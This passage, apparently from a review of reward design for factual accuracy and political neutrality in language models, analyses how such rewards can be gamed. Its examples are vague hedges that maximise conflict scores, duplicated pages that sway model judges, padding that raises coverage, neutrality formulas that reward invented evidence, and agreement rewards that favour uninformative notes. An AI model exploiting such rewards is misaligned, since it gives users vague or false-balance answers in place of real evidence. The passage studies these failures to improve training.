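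They used the score as feedback, but they haven't trained a model on it. Models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and then revised their answers after seeing which claims had conflicting documents. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points across four models. Part of that gain came from better instructions, because a prompt asking for careful use of evidence raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.9 points without the feedback.

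Using the score in training would require many labels. An answer with 30 claims and ten documents needs 300 labels, so a training group of four such answers needs 1,200.

### Why a vague hedge can score best

Under ConflictScore, a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim. Liu and colleagues adopted this rule to encourage answers that acknowledge exceptions. For example, if two documents recommend vaccination and two describe people who shouldn't have it, all four count as supporting a sentence that covers both points. But the rule also gives full credit to sentences that say very little. The table applies the rule to the four documents on fasting.

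| Answer | Claims extracted | Share conflicted | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fasting is beneficial for people with diabetes" | One | 100% | 0.25 |
| "Small studies report benefits, but some guidance advises against fasting" | One, kept whole | 0% | 0 |
| The same sentence | Two, one for each side | 100% | 0.50 |
| "Fasting may suit some people with diabetes and not others" | One | 0% | 0 |

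The vague sentence in the last row gets a perfect score, since every document partly supports it. The informative sentence gets the same score only if the extracting model keeps it whole. If the model splits it, the claim about benefits has a ratio of 0.25 and the claim about the warning 0.75, for an average of 0.50, which is worse than the score for ignoring the warning. Training on this score would push a model towards the vague sentence, because its score doesn't depend on how the claims are extracted.

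Liu and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their prompting experiment. Detailed instructions to attribute information may have produced sentences like "A reports X; B reports Y", and each half then counted as a one-sided claim.

Requiring full support would not solve the problem. In a check on 100 examples, the strict rule detected conflicts with 93% accuracy and the lenient one with 92%. But that check used ready-made claims, so it did not test how the rules would score a hedge. A strict rule would deny credit to both the vague sentence and the informative one, because no single page reports both the benefits and the warning. A verifier has to compare a summary of a dispute with the whole set of documents.

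### Six checks on how an answer uses its sources

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that makes this comparison. A judge model receives the question, the retrieved documents and the answer with its citations. It works through up to six layers and stops at the first failure. The number of the failed layer becomes the label, and an answer that passes every layer gets a 7. The reward is (label − 1)/6.

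| Layer | What the answer must do | Reward if it fails here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cite a real and relevant document for its core claim | 0 |
| 2 | Support the claim with at least two documents | 0.17 |
| 3 | Use documents whose evidence has at least two separate origins | 0.33 |
| 4 | Notice any real conflict among the retrieved documents | 0.50 |
| 5 | If the documents agree, state the consensus without exaggerating or weakening it; if they conflict, name which source holds which position | 0.67 |
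| 6 | If the documents conflict, weigh them by authority, date and consistency, or explain why the evidence is too weak to decide | 0.83 |

An answer that passes every layer earns 1. If the documents agree, there is nothing to weigh, so the judge skips the sixth layer.

Suppose a model writes that fasting is beneficial and cites the two favourable passages. If both passages rest on the same small studies, the answer fails at layer 3 and scores 0.33. If they have separate origins but the answer omits the warning, it scores 0.50. The instructions for layer 5 give "Some sources say yes, others say no" as an example of failure, so a vague hedge scores 0.67. An answer that names the sources and their positions reaches layer 6, where it can pass either by giving a good reason to trust one source over another or by saying that the evidence is too weak to decide and naming what is missing, such as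 a large trial.

These scores sensibly rank a specific account of the conflict above a hedge, and a hedge above an answer that doesn't mention the conflict.

Zhao and colleagues first used the layers to audit 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. Every answer had already passed a correctness check, but 33.2% failed at layer 3 because the several pages each answer cited had a single origin. Another 12.5% overlooked a conflict.

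The team then trained a small judge, which correctly labeled 83.9% of 1,160 test cases, and used its scores to train Qwen3-8B. The documents for each question stayed fixed, so the model could improve only by using them better. When a different model judged the final answers to 512 questions, the mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers labeled 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

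Much of this gain came from the simplest layer, the citation check, which 186 of the 512 answers failed before training and only 20 failed afterwards. Among the answers that passed it, the mean label rose from about 3.9 to 4.3. The model became only slightly better at detecting disagreement between its sources. Of the answers that reached the conflict check, 39% failed it before training and 35% afterwards.

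Scarce evidence also limits the reward. If all the support for a claim comes from one study, no truthful answer can get past label 3. This does no harm while every answer in a training group has the same limit. But if one answer presents copies of the study as separate confirmation and the judge misses it, training will favour that answer over the honest ones.

Zhao and colleagues stress that their reward measures grounding (how well an answer uses the retrieved documents), not factual correctness. If every document is wrong, an answer that compares them carefully can still earn a reward of 1. They recommend using the reward alongside a check on the final answer.

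### Rewarding coverage of viewpoints

Some researchers reward a model for the range of views it presents. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train models to set out in one answer the whole Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable at a given time.

Their training data describes social situations and lists at least five viewpoints on each. Language models wrote most of the viewpoints, and people reviewed the original collection. During training, the model writes its own list of viewpoints, and a program that measures similarity between sentences pairs each one with at most one viewpoint from the reference list. The reward has three parts:

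reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + uniqueness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

Coverage depends on the share of reference viewpoints that the answer matches, and uniqueness on the share of the answer's viewpoints that differ from one another. When the researchers removed the uniqueness part, the model made its answers longer and longer, padding them to raise coverage.

A three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had an average coverage score of 27.2 when the researchers simply asked it for several perspectives. Training with the method raised the score to 46.7. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 39.2 when it was also explicitly asked for several perspectives. On a separate benchmark of social and political questions, GPT-5.4 scored higher than the trained model, with 0.441 against 0.359.

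The formula doesn't account for the evidence behind a viewpoint. That is reasonable for moral questions, where people can disagree without either side making a factual mistake, but risky for scientific ones. Suppose the reference list for a question about climate change has five viewpoints, and one of them denies that humans are warming the planet. An answer that omits the denial can cover at most four-fifths of the list. Including the denial adds as much coverage as including any other viewpoint, and the required format gives it its own line, like the rest.

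### False balance and copied pages

The main objection to rewarding reports of disagreement is that they can create false balance by presenting a lopsided dispute as if the sides had equal support. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, cites a long-standing warning from science communication research that treating a settled question as a two-sided debate weakens public awareness of the consensus.

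Cheon tested whether three small open models showed false balance when users expressed doubts about climate change, vaccines or evolution. In single exchanges about climate change, none did. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, stated the consensus more often when the user was sceptical, although its rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker. A carelessly designed reward for mentioning disagreement could therefore introduce false balance, which these models largely avoided.

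Cattan and colleagues' scheme calls for a neutral summary whenever opinions or research findings conflict. It puts "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" in the same category as the question of whether paracetamol works better than a placebo. If the trials strongly favour one answer about paracetamol, an accurate summary will favour it too, but a judge looking for neutrality might mark that summary down.

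Counting documents makes matters worse, because ConflictScore treats a claim with 99 supporting pages and one contradicting page as conflicted, just like a claim with 50 on each side. The ratio distinguishes them, at 0.01 and 0.50, but a vague hedge still scores 0.01 better than a plain statement of a well-supported fact. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives a conspiracy website the same weight as an authoritative reference. In one of their tests, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After the feedback, it switched to the wrong answer because several pages that looked authoritative said that chewing was illegal too.

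Pages are also easy to copy. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) compares how often model judges accept a claim when shown one news report versus three copies of that report.

| Judge | One report | Three copies from one outlet | Three copies from three outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 0% | 71% |
| phi4 | 21% | 62% | 90% |
| Gemini Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% |

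The copies contain no new evidence, yet all four judges accepted the claim more often when the copies came from three outlets. The effect was largest for the two small models, the kind developers can afford to run on every answer during training. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports related experiments in which models trusted a government source over a social media post until the post appeared twice. Telling the models to consider credibility and repetition reduced this effect.

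Anyone can make a settled question look disputed by publishing the same objection on many sites, and requiring equal evidence for each side would help them do it. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, give the model two supporting pages, two opposing pages and a neutral one to counter large numbers of one-sided pages. This quota would give a fringe view the same weight as a scientific consensus.

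### Weighting by independence and quality

Supporters reply that the verifier should weigh evidence instead of counting pages. Systematic reviews in medicine are an established model for this. Researchers search for all the studies on a question, combine multiple reports of the same study, and judge how reliable each study is. They then give large, careful trials more weight than small or badly designed ones.

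The argument for removing duplicates has a simple mathematical form. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) defines the weight of a piece of evidence as the change it makes to the log-odds of a hypothesis:

weight = log[p after / (1 − p after)] − log[p before / (1 − p before)]

Suppose the probability p that the hypothesis is true starts at 50%, and a study's result is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The study raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, so p becomes 75%. Two more independent studies of the same strength raise the odds to 27:1, or about 96%. Two copies of the first study have a weight of zero and leave p at 75%. A verifier that mistakes the copies for new studies would therefore reward an answer of 96% when the evidence supports only 75%.

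*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares several remedies, including deleting duplicates, giving each origin one vote, and discounting sources according to how much they overlap. Discounting suits sources that are only partly independent, such as two analyses of the same patients.

Two made-up searches show what weighting can do. The first, on whether human activity is the main cause of global warming since 1950, returns ten pages. Four support the claim. Two of these describe the same international assessment, one a national academy's review, and one a separate study. The other six repeat a single blog post that denies the claim. The second search, on fasting and diabetes, returns eight pages. Five favour fasting, based on two small trials, and three oppose it, based on two other trials of similar size and quality.

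For the last row of the table, the assessment has a weight of 10, the review 5, the climate study 4 and the blog post 0.2. All four fasting trials have equal weights.

| How the verifier counts | Evidence against human-caused warming | Evidence against fasting |
|---|---|---|
| Each page once | 6/10 = 60% | 3/8 = 38% |
| Each origin once | 1/4 = 25% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Each origin by its quality | 0.2/19.2 = 1% | 50% |

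Counting pages makes the denial of human-caused warming look like the majority view and an even split on fasting look like a lead for one side. Counting origins corrects the fasting case but still treats a blog post as a quarter of the evidence on warming, a false balance that only the quality weights remove.

A developer could then compare the balance an answer reports with the weighted balance, using a squared penalty like the Brier score. An answer that called the evidence on warming evenly split would lose (0.50 − 0.01)², or about 0.24 points. An answer that said the same about the evidence on fasting would lose nothing.

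The weights are debatable, and the choice matters more for the fasting trials than for the blog post. Doubling the blog post's weight raises its share from 1% to 2%, which changes nothing important. Doubling the weight of one trial that opposes fasting raises the share of evidence against fasting from 50% to 60%, enough to put one side ahead. Still, an answer that reports an even split loses only 0.01 points. The squared penalty is therefore large for false balance and small for minor differences of judgement.

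A percentage still leaves out how much evidence there is. Four small trials and forty large ones can both split evenly, and a patient should know which is the case. The reward would need a separate check on whether the answer describes the size and quality of the studies.

It is less certain that an automated verifier can weigh conflicting evidence. The models in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) detected conflicts more than 89.8% of the time and matched documents to the right side more than 76.2% of the time, but redundant documents still influenced them. False balance does the most damage when the evidence is lopsided, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) reports that a system designed for conflicting sources still had a substantial performance gap, especially when the evidence was more imbalanced.

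Zhao and colleagues' small judge shows a similar weakness. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 at checking whether an answer named the sources on each side of a conflict, and 0.89 at checking whether sources were independent. It scored only 0.71 at checking whether an answer stated a consensus correctly, which is the check that should catch needless doubt about a settled question. A model trained on this judge's scores would get a more reliable signal for describing disputes than for recognising consensus.

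The quality ranking can also settle a dispute before the model has described it. Layer 6 ranks official regulatory documents above independent research institutions, which rank above the media, companies and personal blogs. This order is sensible for checking whether a regulator has approved a drug. It works less well when an official guideline lags behind the research, or when an official body is a party to the dispute. If the judge treats Norland's ministry as an official authority, the ministry's figure of 900 crowns for the welfare system would outrank the university's figure of 400, even though the two figures differ only in what they include.

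## Politically contested claims: following the evidence or staying neutral

The ministry and the university disagree about Norland's welfare costs only because they count different things. A party that wants to cut welfare will still quote the 900 crowns, and one that wants to protect it will quote the 400. Political arguments mix such choices of definition with factual claims and judgements about what is fair, and a verifier can score only some of these.

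### The parts of a minimum-wage claim

Suppose a user asks whether Norland was right to raise its minimum wage, and the model replies, "Yes. It raised pay for 200,000 workers and eliminated few jobs, and it was only fair." In this made-up case, payroll records confirm that 200,000 workers got a raise, but two research teams disagree about how many jobs were lost. One compares employment in Norland with employment in its neighbours and estimates that the increase eliminated 2,000 jobs. The other compares employment in Norland with its earlier trend and estimates 12,000.

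Whether job losses are "few" depends on how they are defined as well as on judgement, because employers can cut hours instead of staff. If each of the 200,000 workers loses one hour of a 40-hour week, the lost hours equal 5,000 full-time jobs. The first team's estimate is therefore 2,000 lost jobs if only jobs count and 7,000 if hours count too.

| Part of the answer | Kind of claim | What a verifier can score |
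|---|---|---|
| Pay rose for 200,000 workers | Empirical and settled | Whether the records support the number |
| The rise cost some number of jobs | Empirical and disputed | Whether the answer reports both estimates and weighs the methods fairly |
| That number is "few" | Partly definitional | Whether the answer explains what it counts |
| The rise was "only fair" | Value judgement | Whether the answer says who holds this view |

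More research could narrow the gap between 2,000 and 12,000 lost jobs, but it can't settle the question in the last row. Two people can agree that the rise eliminated exactly 2,000 jobs and still disagree about whether higher pay for 200,000 other workers was worth it.

A model can still take sides when its value judgements go unscored. As with "lavish" in the welfare claim, a check that skips opinions wouldn't penalise "Yes" or "only fair". It would also miss one-sided selection, since an answer with five true claims about higher pay and none about jobs has perfect precision. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists selective evidence and one-sided framing among the forms bias can take even when every fact is correct.

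### Stating findings whoever dislikes them

Some people want the reward to follow the evidence on political subjects as it does elsewhere. If studies clearly show that a policy reduced employment, the model should say so, even if the finding embarrasses the party that introduced it. If the evidence is mixed, the model should say that instead. Otherwise, a party could exempt any inconvenient fact from checking just by disputing it. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that almost any factual issue can become political, and give climate change as an example.

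The difficulty is deciding who judges. In *Truthful AI* (2021), an early account of this problem, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. Negligent falsehoods are easier to assess than lies, because nobody has to work out what the system believed. Under their proposal, new institutions would evaluate systems before release and judge their statements afterwards. Evans and colleagues warned that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda.

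Reference documents controlled by an interested party would do the same damage in a factuality reward. If Norland's labour ministry chose the documents, it could include the study that found 2,000 lost jobs and leave out the one that found 12,000. The model would learn to state 2,000 without qualification, and testing it against the same documents would not reveal the problem.

Defenders can reply that every alternative also needs a judge, whether a panel of raters or a model that grades neutrality. If the developer publishes the list of documents, others can at least inspect it. The negligence standard also gives the judge less power, because only clear errors count as negligent. Claiming that the rise eliminated 2,000 or 12,000 jobs would not be negligent, but claiming that it eliminated 200,000 would be. This is a good answer for crude falsehoods, but it doesn't help when the reference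 contains only true documents chosen to favour one side.

### A political lean from training on non-political facts

Bias can also enter a reward without anyone intending it. Fulay and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied reward models, which learn from examples how to score a text. Unlike the verifiers described so far, these models don't look anything up.

The team trained its reward models on four datasets meant to represent truth. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, FEVER has facts about people and things from Wikipedia, and SciQ has science questions. The fourth contains about 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that the researchers generated with GPT-4 and Gemini. Each training example paired a true statement with a false one, and the model learned to score the true one higher. The researchers used models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion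 parameters from Pythia, a family of open models. They trained each of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset five times, on different splits of the data.

They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that the law should require paid family leave, and the right-leaning one is that employers should decide.

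In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements received the higher average score. The gap usually grew with model size. Three existing reward models, trained on human preferences instead of facts, also leaned left. The largest leaned most, but the three also differed in training data.

Political content in the training data could have explained this, so the researchers searched for it by keyword and read the matches. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of every other dataset touched on politics, including 35 SciQ examples about climate change. They removed this material before training the models that produced the 11-of-12 result. A separate GPT-3.5 search of 1,000 examples from each dataset also found little political content.

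The researchers also tested whether writing style could explain the lean. If words such as "not" appear more often in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a reward model could learn to penalize the word itself. The team trained a simple program that uses only sequences of up to three words. On the generated facts, it showed a lean similar to that of the larger models, so style may well explain the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its scores had no clear relationship to the larger models' scores, so crude word patterns are an unlikely explanation there. However, a language model can also pick up tone, which such a simple program would mostly miss.

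One of several remaining explanations is that scientific claims often appear near left-leaning opinions in the text Pythia was trained on before the experiment. If so, training the model to prefer one could raise its score for the other.

Another possibility is that the left-leaning statements are more accurate on average. The study can't test this, because nobody labelled the political statements true or false. Many are opinions about what governments should do, for example on family leave, so they can't be labelled this way and accuracy can't explain a preference between them.

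The differences between topics don't fit the accuracy explanation well either. Adding the study's overall coefficient for political lean to its coefficient for each topic gives the gap between left- and right-leaning statements on that topic, in the reward models' arbitrary units. Among the models trained on facts, left-leaning statements scored 0.23 higher on labour unions, 0.11 higher on renewable energy and 0.07 higher on climate change. On the minimum wage the gap was only 0.01. Right-leaning statements scored 0.03 higher on taxation and 0.15 higher on the death penalty. If accuracy explained the scores, we might expect the largest gap on climate change, where the science is firmest, rather than on labour unions.

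Another weakness is that GPT-3.5, which wrote the statements, may have written one side's views more appealingly. Some of the published right-leaning samples are complaints about the left's proposal, such as "Government subsidies for clean energy distort the market and waste taxpayer money." A reward model that scores positive statements higher would mark these down whatever their politics. A small model that classified the statements gave the left-leaning ones an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones only 0.65 of being conservative. Two of the researchers read random samples and found no apolitical or inappropriate statements, but they warn that the two sides' statements may differ systematically in style.

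The truth labels weren't perfect either. Fulay and colleagues estimated that 90–95% of the generated statements were objectively true or false. One of their sample falsehoods, that the earth's population is about 6 billion, was correct around 1999.

The experiment is now dated, and it tested small models. It is good evidence that training a reward model to prefer true statements can change how it scores political opinions, but weaker evidence about rewards that score each claim separately, because a verifier that skips opinions would never score the statements about family leave.

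Later tests have used finished chatbots, so they can't isolate the effect of training on facts. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. But perceived slant is a poor measure of accuracy, since a reader may see bias in a true statement they dislike.

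### Staying neutral between the sides

Supporters of neutrality argue first that users have a right to make up their own minds. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) argues that a model that favours one side, whether by arguing more persuasively for it or by refusing to discuss the other, shows too little respect for people's independence. One chatbot may also talk to millions of voters, so even a slight bias could have more effect than the same bias in a newspaper columnist.

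A neutral model asked about Norland's minimum wage would give the number of workers who gained, both estimates of lost jobs, and unions' and employers' reasons for their positions. It would leave out "Yes" and "only fair". Users who care most about low pay could use the answer, as could those who care most about unemployment.

Neutrality is harder to turn into a reward. One simple method is to send the model two requests from opposite sides and compare the answers:

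reward = 1 − |quality of one answer − quality of the other|

Suppose one user asks for evidence that a minimum-wage rise increased pay, and another asks for evidence that it reduced pay. Payroll records support the first claim, and no evidence supports the second. The table uses made-up quality ratings to show how a grader might score each answer for persuasiveness and detail.

| What the model does | Quality of the two answers | Reward |
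|---|---|---|
| Gives strong evidence for the first claim and says there is none for the second | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gives strong evidence for the first and invents some for the second | 0.9 and 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Gives a vague answer to both | 0.2 and 0.2 | 1.0 |

If models are rewarded for staying at the midpoint between the parties, the honest model scores worst. This is the false balance described in the previous section, and parties can exploit it. If one party adopts a more extreme claim, the midpoint moves, and the trained model's answers move with it even though the evidence hasn't changed.

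Most supporters of neutrality would reject this formula. They would apply neutrality to value judgements and unresolved evidence, and accuracy to everything else. In its guidelines, Anthropic asks for several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, and for factual accuracy on any topic. On this version, a grader should give the honest answers in the table full marks. The two sides then agree about the first and last rows of the minimum-wage table. They can still disagree about the second row, because somebody has to decide whether the studies of lost jobs amount to a consensus.

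### Rewarding what opponents both accept

A third approach avoids appointing a single judge by asking people who usually disagree. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, works this way. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) explained the method in *Birdwatch*, which was the feature's original name. In simplified form, the program assumes that:

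rating ≈ average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The program estimates all these quantities from the ratings alone, without asking anyone which party they support. If one group consistently likes notes that another group dislikes, the program gives the groups opposite viewpoints. The slant term then accounts for support that comes from only one group. The remaining support is the note's helpfulness, which determines whether the note appears.

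Suppose 900 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning volunteers rate two notes about Norland's minimum wage. For simplicity, we ignore differences in how generously volunteers rate and treat a note's helpfulness as the midpoint between the two groups' ratings.

| Note | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | All raters who approve | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The rise was a triumph for workers" | 90% | 10% | 82% | 50% |
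| "Payroll records show higher pay for 200,000 workers" | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A simple vote would choose the slogan. The midpoint favours the factual note, and adding more left-leaning raters wouldn't change that.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Haiwen Li, Soham De and colleagues (2025) proposed using such ratings as a reward for training language models, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. The models would write notes alongside people, but people would still decide which ones appear. The reward rises only if a single note satisfies people on different sides, unlike a reward for covering as many viewpoints as possible.

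However, rewarding agreement can favour vague notes over accurate ones. Suppose new research shows conclusively that the minimum-wage rise cost 8,000 jobs. If 95% of right-leaning raters and only 30% of left-leaning raters accept a note reporting this, it scores 62.5%, the midpoint of the two rates. A note saying that the rise "affected both workers and employers" might satisfy 75% of each group and score higher, while giving readers almost no information. A false note would also score well if both sides believed it. Li, De and colleagues recognise the related danger that models could learn to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate.

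Supporters can reply that raters judge the note and its sources, not just the conclusion, so careful evidence can persuade people who dislike the result. Rejection also has limited consequences on X, because most proposed notes never appear and a note's absence doesn't mean it is false.

The second reply doesn't apply to training. Suppose the model writes both the note about 8,000 jobs and the vague note, and the reward is the midpoint. The group average is 68.75%, so the accurate note scores 6.25 points below it, and the update makes that note less likely. A safer design would check the facts first and use cross-party ratings only to choose among notes that pass. That would remove false notes that both sides like, but the vague note would still pass and be chosen. The developer would also need to reward the amount of relevant information, much as Chen and colleagues rewarded detail.

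### What US government buyers ask for

The US government has asked for language models that are both truthful and neutral. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It applies only to models that federal agencies buy.

The order sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" bars them from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem,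 the vendor pays for removing the system.

The principles are compatible on paper, because reporting a true finding is not manipulation, but they can conflict in practice. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts of DEI, but researchers can test some claims about them, for example by sending employers identical applications under different names. If such a study found that employers replied more often to some names than others, the first principle would favour reporting the result, while a cautious vendor might leave it out to comply with the second. The order also condemns suppressing factual information about race or sex, which would support including the study.

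The rule on uncertainty has a similar problem. A model must acknowledge doubt when reliable sources conflict, but the order doesn't specify who decides which sources are reliable. An official who considered the study estimating 12,000 lost jobs unreliable could expect a model to state the other study's figure of 2,000 as settled, while one who trusted both studies would expect it to report the disagreement.

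Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, then set out procurement terms in memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. His office oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Every new request for a language model must include contract terms on the principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. National security systems are exempt, although the memorandum encourages agencies to apply it there too. It expires after two years unless the office extends it.

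The terms mostly concern documents. A vendor must supply:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency can ask for more, including the standing instructions that set how the model should respond when information is incomplete or contradictory. It can also ask for the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. The memorandum sets no minimum score for accuracy or neutrality and doesn't specify a reference for checking facts.

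Hickok (2026) identifies this gap, among others, in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*. She objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". She also argues that language models have no mechanism for determining factuality. That is too strong, because a model with a search tool can compare a claim with sources, and training with such checks has reduced false claims. But her criticism of the memorandum still holds, because the memorandum never explains which sources an agency should treat as correct.

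Agencies have since responded differently. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance that made the memorandum's requirements mandatory in its own purchasing. In June, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, published a draft contract clause. The draft still required models to follow the "unbiased AI principles", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

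Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). CGP (2026), a contractors' group, told the agency that most contractors build on or use somebody else's model and can't guarantee its neutrality. ACT (2026), a technology trade group, asked the agency to make clear that ordinary, good-faith choices of training data would not break the principles.

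The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency had removed most uses of "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually and must still ensure that the models acknowledge uncertainty. They have seven days to report any major change that makes a model more biased or less truthful.

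The new wording reduces the conflict between truthfulness and neutrality, but it gives the government more discretion in judging models. Under the clause, the government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It may also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. Evans and colleagues' warning about political capture applies here, because an administration could write the tests and keep them private.

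The Pentagon kept both principles. In *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, Harper (2026) reports that a memorandum of 20 October 2026 tells Pentagon buyers that compliance is mandatory and gives them standard contract language. Buyers can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase. A vendor that sells the same model to both customers may therefore face an explicit neutrality requirement in one contract and a mainly factual one in the other.

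### How OpenAI and Anthropic define and test neutrality

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. A user can ask for a one-sided speech, but the model shouldn't drift towards the user's politics because of hints in the conversation. OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. An update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This matters in politics because many loaded questions contain a disputed claim.

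Anthropic's published guidelines from November 2025 ask Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms, and describe each side in words that side would accept. The company also rewards these habits through what it calls character training, which uses reinforcement learning to favour answers that are closer to a written list of traits. One trait is that Claude tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as either conservative or liberal.

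That trait could conflict with accuracy. If one party accepts a well-supported finding and the other rejects it, stating the finding makes the model sound like it supports the first party. A grader that looked only at the trait would give a vaguer answer a higher score. Anthropic's separate guideline on factual accuracy should prevent this, but the published description doesn't cover how training weighs the trait against accuracy.

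Both companies have published tests in which one language model grades answers to political questions.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | About 500, covering 100 topics from five political angles each | 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, covering 150 topics |
| What the grader looks for | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, giving personal opinions, covering one side, refusing without good reason | Equally good help for both sides, mention of opposing views, refusals |
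| Main grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Separate score for factual accuracy | None | None |

OpenAI scored answers for political bias from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Its older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and strongly liberal questions increased bias more than strongly conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That estimate covers all responses, most of which aren't about politics, so it doesn't show how often political answers are biased.

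In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison was not entirely equal, because the Claude models had Anthropic's instructions on political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no standing instructions.

A model can get a high score without balancing each answer, by writing equally strong one-sided essays for both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned opposing views in only 35% of its responses. Matching essays are fair to two users who ask for opposite sides, but each user reads only one essay. OpenAI's test doesn't penalize one-sided answers either if the user asked for a single side.

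The two graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Two models can share the same blind spot, so their agreement doesn't prove them right. They also sometimes applied the rules differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

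The lack of an accuracy score is a more serious limitation. OpenAI's definition of bias exempts factual disagreement with the user, and its rule on one-sided coverage applies only where several views are legitimate, but the grader has to classify views as legitimate without looking anything up. The test also excludes web search, so it doesn't cover how ChatGPT selects sources. Anthropic's grader checks for similarly strong evidence on both sides, which is reasonable for questions of values but wrong when the evidence strongly favors one side.

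A high score for political neutrality doesn't establish that a model is accurate. Hickok describes a complaint from civil society groups, including her own, that Grok had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points used by Holocaust deniers. Yet Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. The complaint and the test may concern different versions of Grok, and the test, which uses paired requests, wasn't designed to find such statements. But M-26-04 gives pairs of political prompts as an example of the evidence an agency may request, so a vendor could submit a score like Grok's without showing that the model's claims are true.

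## Whether training against a verifier produces false certainty

When a verifier returns only 1 or 0, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a model gets no extra reward for saying "probably" when uncertainty is justified. Critics of factuality rewards therefore suspect that this training teaches models to sound more certain than they should.

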